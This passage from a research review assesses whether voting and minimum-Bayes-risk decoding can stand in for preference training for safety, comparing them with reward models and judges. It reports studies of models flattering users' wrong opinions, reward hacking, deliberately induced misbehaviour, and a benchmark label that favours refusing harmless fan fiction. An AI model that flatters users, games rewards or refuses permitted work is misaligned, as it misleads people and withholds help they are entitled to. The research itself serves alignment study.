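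The method needs a minority that knows the right answer and expects the majority to be wrong, which language models rarely provided. On BoolQ, the method did better than an ordinary vote for some models and worse for others, by at most about two points. On HLE, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried reversing the method's choice, and the reversed rule was right 80% of the time, which on two-option questions means the method itself was right only about 20% of the time. The reversed rule did no better than chance on the other sets, so a developer would need labelled questions to know when to use it.

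Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to a single model's probabilities. Each possible response $r$ to a question $q$ gets the score

$$\tau(r, q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{“?”})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response after a bare question mark, which estimates how common the wording is in general. Suppose a model is asked which fruit Adam and Eve ate. With invented numbers, "an apple" might have a probability of 0.3 after the question and 0.01 after the bare question mark, while "the Bible does not specify" has 0.06 and 0.0005. "An apple" is five times as likely after the question, but its score is 30 and the correct answer's is 120.

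Goel tested this on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that tend to attract popular misconceptions. Choosing the highest-scoring response instead of the most probable one raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points overall and up to 70 in some categories, though it didn't help in every category. This is good evidence that a model's most likely answer can be false even when its probabilities contain a better signal of the truth.

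The models were GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are old and had not been through preference training. They chose from lists of human-written answers, nearly half of which were correct. In open-ended sampling, a strange falsehood could score well because it is rare in general. The method works by discounting common answers, so its success would be evidence against using agreement alone as a guide to truth.

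### Flattery of the user's view

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a particular problem for voting because every sample responds to the same stated opinion, so the flattering answer may be the most common one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. If a model agreed at the average rate on every question, a majority vote over 25 samples would agree with the user about 92% of the time.

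*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows that flattery can be very consistent. It presented a model with opposite opinions on the same topic, 20 times each. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. It was similarly agreeable about tea and coffee, but not about established facts such as the shape of the Earth, where it always agreed with one position and never with the other. Voting would preserve both the flattery on matters of taste and the factual answers.

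There is little direct evidence on whether voting reduces sycophancy, but it could help where a model usually resists and only sometimes gives in. *BrokenMath* (2025) tested other ways of using extra computation when users present false theorems. Qwen3-4B went along with the false theorems 55.5% of the time. A multi-step agent system reduced this to 43.1%, and a version designed to check for sycophancy reduced it to 32.1%. Using the model's own confidence to detect sycophancy made little difference.

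Presenting opposite opinions suggests a better way to use repeated sampling. A system could ask the same question with the user's opinion, with the opposite opinion and with no opinion. If the answer follows the opinion each time, the model is flattering the user, which more samples from the original prompt would not reveal.

Methods that target sycophancy directly usually rely on examples of it. In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that sycophancy often enters a chain of reasoning in a few sentences, such as a decision to go with the user's suggestion. They trained small classifiers to detect this in the model's activations and adjusted the activations when the classifier's score rose too high. This reduced sycophancy in both the reasoning and the final answers of three models.

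Preference training does not always make a model more honest. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute some confident errors to training that rewards typical-sounding answers, and annotators who like agreement can teach a model to flatter. But training with a better target can work. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that its reinforcement learning method raised truthfulness scores by 31.9 to 46.4 points across several kinds of sycophancy, while asking models to check their own answers added at most 3.6 points.

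## How the gains compare with trained reward models and judges

To replace preference training, consensus decoding has to compete with systems that use learned preferences, either to choose among the same samples or to train the model that produces them. An improvement over a single sample doesn't show that it can. Most published comparisons measure general response quality, so they provide only indirect evidence about harmlessness and honesty.

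### Five chat models and thirty candidates

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) drew 30 responses to each prompt from five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and compared several rules for choosing one. Their main utility function was Prometheus-2-7B, an LLM judge that grades a response from 1 to 5. Prometheus works with or without a reference answer, so it can be used both for best-of-N, where it grades each response on its own, and for MBR decoding, where it grades each response with every other sample in turn as the reference.

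GPT-4o scored the results on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared responses to 805 varied instructions with GPT-4's responses to produce a length-adjusted win rate. On MT-Bench, it scored answers in 80 two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain over greedy decoding.

| Rule for choosing among 30 responses | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
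| Longest response | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| MBR with SFR-Embedder (whole-text embeddings) | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| MBR with ROUGE-1 (shared words) | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore (similarity of tokens in context) | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.6 | +0.28 |

Agreement alone and the judge alone each gained less than two points on AlpacaEval, and combining them gained slightly more than the two added together. The gains from ROUGE and BERTScore were small, but they appeared on all five models.

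A simple change to the sampling settings did almost as well as plain agreement. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p set to 0.5, a single response from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-70B beat greedy decoding by 1.5 points on average. Choosing among 30 responses by ROUGE agreement gained about 1.9 points on the same models.

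Other embedding models gave different results from SFR-Embedder. On the same two Llama models, Nomic gained 1.6 points, while NV-Embed lost 0.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that embedders separate texts well at a broad level but miss small differences between similar answers. The harmlessness tests of MBR-BoN also used embeddings to measure agreement, so their results might change with a different embedder.

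Universal self-consistency, in which a model picks the consensus response, gained 2.4 points on two Llama-3.1 models. The model was prompted to consider only consistency and to ignore quality and correctness. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with Prometheus, a trained judge, gained 4.9 points on the same models.

Volunteers in a small human study favored MBR decoding over greedy decoding, as GPT-4o did. They compared the two methods on 60 prompts, using Llama-2-70B and Prometheus. They preferred the MBR response 18 times and the greedy one 10 times, and had no preference on the rest. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five, so the study alone can't confirm the gain.

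### Why a judge does better with references

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with six judges, and MBR decoding beat best-of-N with every judge. The figures are again average gains over greedy decoding.

| Judge | Best-of-N | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7b | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33b | +0.01 | +0.31 |
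| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-70b-Instruct | +0.06 | +0.41 |

One explanation is that grading is easier with a reference answer. Without one, a judge may accept "four" as the number of moons Mars has, but it will detect the conflict if the reference answer is "two". Earlier research found that even GPT-4 judges better with a human-written reference. MBR decoding has no such reference, so it uses the model's other samples, which help only if they are right often enough.

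Averaging could also explain the gain. In best-of-N, Prometheus gives each of 30 responses a single whole-number grade, so at least six must share a grade, and ties for first place are likely. In MBR decoding, each response gets the average of 29 grades, which can separate responses that would otherwise tie. If the errors in those grades were independent, averaging would also cut the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{29}$, or about five. The real reduction is smaller because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes about the same response.

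Part of the apparent advantage of consensus may come from using the judge more often. Grading each response 29 times without a reference and averaging the grades would help separate the two explanations, but Wu and colleagues leave the question to future work.

References could do harm when most samples are unsafe. The prompt for the Llama judges describes the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, although it is another sample, and says a good response should share its content and style. If 20 of 30 responses comply with a dangerous request, most references for any refusal will be harmful answers that the prompt presents as ideal. Best-of-N with the same judge avoids this problem.

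The grading instructions for Prometheus don't mention harm either. They list qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and reserve the lowest grade for an unhelpful, incorrect answer that teaches the user nothing. A bare refusal could nearly fit that description. A developer who wanted this system to improve harmlessness would have to add that value to the instructions.

A reward model built for RLHF did slightly better than consensus decoding with a judge of similar size. Best-of-N with Starling-RM-7B gained 0.34 on MT-Bench, against 0.28 for MBR decoding with Prometheus-2-7B. Wu and colleagues suggest that Starling may suit chat better, and that its continuous scores can separate responses that Prometheus would grade equally. With the largest judges, MBR decoding gained more than Starling, at 0.39 and 0.41.

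### How much of the gain comes from earlier training

The largest gains in these experiments are weak evidence that consensus can replace preference training. The best utility functions were themselves models trained to follow instructions or judge quality, and the responses came from models that Meta had already tuned for chat.

The gains from MBR decoding with ROUGE come closest to showing the effect of agreement alone, because ROUGE only counts shared words. On AlpacaEval, they are a little over a third of the gain with Prometheus. A better judge also increases the gain, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from what the judge has learned.

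Wu and colleagues mention only supervised fine-tuning of the chat models, but Meta also used preference training, with RLHF for Llama 2 and a mix of methods including DPO for Llama 3. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, note that Llama's later training also included repeated rejection sampling and best-of-N selection, which train a model on the best of its own responses. In the main comparison, Wu and colleagues were therefore applying consensus decoding to models that already had preference training.

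In another part of the study, Wu and colleagues used models without preference training. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which had only been pretrained, on 3,000 example conversations. They didn't use Meta's chat versions because they wanted to avoid inheriting biases from earlier tuning. Their results allow a rough comparison between consensus decoding on a model without preference training and a preference-trained model from the same base. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates.

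| Model and decoding method | 7B (%) | 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only, greedy | 5.2 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only, MBR with Prometheus | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| Meta's chat model, greedy | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Meta's chat model, MBR with Prometheus | 17.7 | 23.4 |

MBR decoding closed about half of the gap between the fine-tuned models and Meta's chat models. This is a substantial gain without changing any weights, but it depended on a trained judge. The gap reflects differences in supervised fine-tuning data as well as preference training. AlpacaEval measures general quality, so the table doesn't show how much consensus decoding would narrow a gap in safety.

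### What it costs, and moving the cost into training

MBR decoding makes $N(N-1)$ comparisons, so 30 candidates need 870 judge calls per prompt, compared with 30 for best-of-N. In tests with Llama-2-70B, the benefit levelled off at around 20 candidates, where MBR needs 380 calls and best-of-N needs 20. Jinnai and Ariu's faster algorithm could cut the 870 calls to about 110 to 220 if its four- to eightfold speed-up carried over.

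Comparing responses by word overlap or embeddings takes much less compute than running a judge on each pair. But these utility functions give small or inconsistent gains, so reaching the quality in the last row of the first table requires the extra compute for a judge.

Preference training takes more compute at the start, but the trained model then needs to generate only one response per prompt. Wu and colleagues used MBR decoding to produce the training data. In each of three rounds, they took 3,000 new prompts, sampled 12 responses to each, and scored them with Prometheus. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preference pair for DPO, then sampled from the newly trained model in the next round.

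Compared with MBR decoding, training soon saves more judge calls than it uses. Each training prompt needs $12 \times 11 = 132$ judge calls, so all three rounds need about 1.2 million. MBR decoding with 30 candidates would use that many after roughly 1,400 user prompts. The three rounds also need 108,000 sampled responses, which MBR decoding would use after 3,600 prompts. Training takes additional compute, but a widely used model answers far more than 3,600 prompts.

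After three rounds of training on MBR pairs, the 13B model's AlpacaEval win rate with greedy decoding rose from 8.2% to 15.3%, above the 13.6% that the original model reached with MBR decoding. The 7B model reached 8.9%, slightly below the 10.0% from MBR decoding. On MT-Bench, both trained models did better than MBR decoding. Training on pairs from best-of-N with the same judge helped less, with AlpacaEval win rates of 12.8% for the 13B model and 6.4% for the 7B. In a human comparison on 60 prompts, volunteers preferred the 13B model trained on MBR pairs 28 times and the original 6 times.

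This kind of self-training is still preference training, with a judge and the model's own samples supplying the labels. Learning from pairs mattered, since the 7B model reached 6.5% after three rounds when it learned only to imitate the winning responses, compared with 8.9% for DPO.

The method worked poorly when the labels came from agreement alone. With ROUGE in place of Prometheus, the 7B model's win rate went from 5.2% to 5.4% after three rounds of DPO. This is one of the clearest tests of whether agreement can replace judgement, because the starting model had no preference training and ROUGE does not assess quality. The result suggests that most of the useful signal came from the judge, though it concerns general instructions, and a better measure of agreement might do more.

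MBR self-training produced large gains in response quality as judged by GPT-4o, but had no clear effect on truthfulness. The 7B model's TruthfulQA score rose from 51.6 to 52.6, while the 13B model's fell from 48.4 to 47.4. Wu and colleagues included TruthfulQA to check that training did no damage, and the training did almost none.

### Votes weighted by a learned reward

Agreement and a learned reward often work better together than either does alone. Jinnai and Ariu tested a rule that weights each sample's vote by its reward:

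$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y')\, R(x, y')$$

MBR-BoN adds a candidate's own reward to its average similarity, whereas this rule gives more credit for resembling high-reward responses. Suppose six of ten responses comply with a dangerous request and four refuse, and similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. Plain MBR decoding scores a compliant response at 0.6 and a refusal at 0.4. If the reward model gives every compliant response 1 and every refusal 2, this rule scores them at 0.6 and 0.8 and picks a refusal.

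Jinnai and Ariu sampled 128 responses to each AlpacaEval instruction from Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used SHP-Large as the reward model and a stronger one, OASST, to score the results. MBR decoding scored below best-of-N without the reward and above it when weighted by the reward. SHP-Large was the least accurate reward model in the later harmlessness tests of MBR-BoN, yet on these general instructions, choosing responses by its scores alone still worked better than choosing them by agreement alone.

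The number of samples also affects whether voting or a learned reward is more useful. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) compared the two with 2 to 16 samples per question on school maths, medical reasoning and a broad set of harder questions. The learned reward did best with few samples, voting improved as samples were added, and voting weighted by reward did best overall.

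A simple calculation shows why voting starts slowly. Suppose two samples each have a chance $p$ of being right. If they disagree, the vote is tied and the system has to pick at random, so its accuracy is

$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p$$

If two independent samples are each right with probability $p$, a majority vote that breaks ties at random is also right with probability $p$, so it does no better than a single sample. A reward model that picks the right answer with probability $a$ when exactly one sample is right has an accuracy of $p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$. With $p$ at 50% and $a$ at 70%, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

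Fanconi and colleagues trained their reward model on expert solutions, not preferences. It learned to distinguish those solutions, and model responses that reached the same answer, from wrong or deliberately damaged ones. Its success is therefore evidence for learned rewards in general rather than for preference training specifically, and it applies only to problems with definite answers. They acknowledge that they didn't test open-ended tasks.

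### A proof about best-of-N

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-N with the right number of samples is close to the best possible rule for maximizing win rate. Win rate is the chance that the chosen response is truly better than a random one from the reference policy, with ties counting as half.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which the reward model misranks two ordinary samples, and let $\pi^*$ be a better policy to compare with. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that policy's by at most

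$$N\varepsilon + \sum_{y} \max\!\big(0,\; \pi^*(y) - N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

As in the bound from Huang and colleagues, the term for the reward model's errors grows with $N$, while the second term shrinks. For example, if the reference policy refuses a dangerous request one time in 20 and the better policy always refuses, the second term is 0.5 at $N = 10$ and zero at $N = 20$.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no rule using only the samples and the learned reward can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. The limit applies to consensus rules too, because a fixed similarity function contains no information about which responses the reward model has misjudged. The limit is for the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the gains from MBR-BoN.

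The bound is also loose at realistic error rates. With $N = 30$ and a 5% error rate, the first term is 1.5, which is more than the largest possible shortfall. Win rate measures safety only if the comparisons behind it take safety into account. Otherwise, a model could win more often by giving clearer answers to dangerous questions.

Drawing too many samples can still make best-of-N over-optimise the reward. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random response from a fixed top fraction of the samples, such as the highest-scoring eighth (16 of 128). They prove that the guarantee for this version doesn't weaken as $N$ grows.

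### How accurate reward models are on safety

Ichihara and colleagues measured harmlessness directly and found that choosing responses by agreement alone usually beat best-of-N with a very poor reward model and usually lost to best-of-N with a good one. Which method does better therefore depends on how accurately reward models judge safety.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models and judges. For each prompt, the model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The safety section has 450 prompts, with every example checked by hand. The factuality section tests whether a model prefers an accurate response to three inaccurate ones. The table shows five of the highest-ranked systems.

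| System | Type | Safety (%) | Factuality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 96.9 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 96.7 | 84.6 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | LLM judge | 91.3 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 89.5 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 88.1 | 75.5 |

A reward model with 8 billion parameters did better on safety than much larger general-purpose models acting as judges. Across the 21 top-ranked systems, scores ranged from 88% to 97% on safety and from 67% to 87% on factuality. Learned preferences were therefore a better guide to safety than to factuality. These results are from mid-2025, and newer systems may do better.

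Each safety example combines one response that doesn't comply with three that do, so a majority vote on whether to comply would be wrong every time. The best reward models choose correctly on about 97% of prompts. This shows that a reward model can identify a safe response when it is outnumbered, but not how often that happens in ordinary samples, because Malik and colleagues chose the ratio deliberately.

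The same design may inflate the scores. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags six of the safety examples as questionable. In one, the response labeled correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* episode script on copyright grounds, while a rejected response offers harmless fan fiction. The top systems miss only about 14 of the 450 examples, so a few bad labels could account for a large share of their remaining errors.

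Some reward models are also fragile. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered prompts and responses in a set of requests that a model should refuse. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points for UltraRM-13b, an older reward model, but changed by no more than about 4 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) found weaknesses in models that judge the actions of AI agents, a newer setting. Models with stronger general abilities were not always better at judging safety, which the paper attributes to a lack of targeted training.

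A reward model's high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee good results when it is used for training. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores were a good guide to best-of-N performance, but that RLHF results could be much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different model families, even if the reward model scored well.

### The missing test on safety

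The most informative experiment would apply consensus decoding to a model without preference training and compare it with the preference-trained version of the same model on harmlessness or honesty. No such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The Llama experiments above come close, but they measure general quality and use a trained judge.

A fair test would also have to measure whether the responses make sense. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares a base model with ten versions trained by AI agents and with an instruction-tuned model from NVIDIA. The base model refused 61% of harmful requests, while NVIDIA's model refused 99%. The base model also did well on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and FORTRESS, a test of dangerous answers, but only because it seldom answered coherently. Three of the agent-trained models refused 54% to 64% of the harmful requests and gave more useful help with those requests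 than the base model did.

Voting could raise a refusal rate like the base model's, but probably not to 99%. Even if every harmful request had the same 61% chance of refusal, a majority of 25 samples would refuse only about 87% of the time. Voting would help less if refusals were concentrated on certain requests.

Preference-trained models vary widely in how they handle risky requests. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scores responses to such requests from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, while the other 12 models ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A substitute for preference training would be far less useful if it matched the weakest of these models than if it matched the strongest. The score also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

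Africa and Mani come closest to comparing base and tuned models, though they studied training for consistency instead of consensus decoding. They fine-tuned seven open models to misbehave in controlled ways. They then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by keeping only answers that stay the same across formats, and measured whether the misbehaviour became more or less common.

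Training for consistency usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring. It also usually reduced the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. But it usually increased sycophancy, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The researchers tested for sycophancy by having users propose wrong answers to simple maths problems, such as 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, and checking whether the model agreed.

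Earlier instruction tuning seems to have protected the models, since sycophancy rose by 19.8% in base models but fell by 0.2% in instruction-tuned ones. If consensus decoding behaved the same way, it would be riskiest in models that lack preference training, where a substitute is most needed. The comparison is indirect because none of the seven methods was a vote or MBR decoding, and all of the models had first learned to misbehave.

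Africa and Mani also prove a more general result about systems that return the highest-scoring of several samples. Misbehaviour becomes more common if higher-scoring responses are more likely to misbehave, and less common if they are less likely to. With many samples, a response's average similarity to the rest is close to a fixed score, so the result applies to MBR decoding too. A developer could check which case holds by labelling some responses as safe or unsafe and seeing which kind tends to score higher.

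Choosing the most consistent response explained little of the improvement in these experiments. Fine-tuning a model on its own responses, without choosing among them, produced much of the reduction in the less stable faults. Selection and revision contributed to the rise in sycophancy. The good results are therefore weak evidence that this kind of selection makes a model safer.

### Self-evaluation without consensus

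An older method shows that a model without preference training can become safer at decoding time. *RAIN* (2023) has a model evaluate its own response as it writes. If the evaluation is poor, the software rewinds and tries a different continuation, searching through a tree of short token sequences. The weights don't change. On prompts about harmful topics, this raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless responses from 82% to 97%.

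RAIN relies on the model's judgement instead of agreement among continuations. It prompts the model to say whether the text is harmful, so a single safe continuation can be chosen even if most of the alternatives are unsafe. The result supports the idea that pretraining gives a model some understanding of harm, but RAIN has to prompt for that understanding explicitly. The experiment is also from 2023 and used a model and a test that are now old.

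*PromptCD* (2026) also works without changing the weights. It runs the model with two prompts, one for the desired behaviour and one for the opposite, and favours tokens that are more likely under the first prompt than under the second. It raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3's score on a harmlessness test from 9.85% to 38.67%. As with RAIN, the developer has to describe the desired behaviour but needs no new preference labels.
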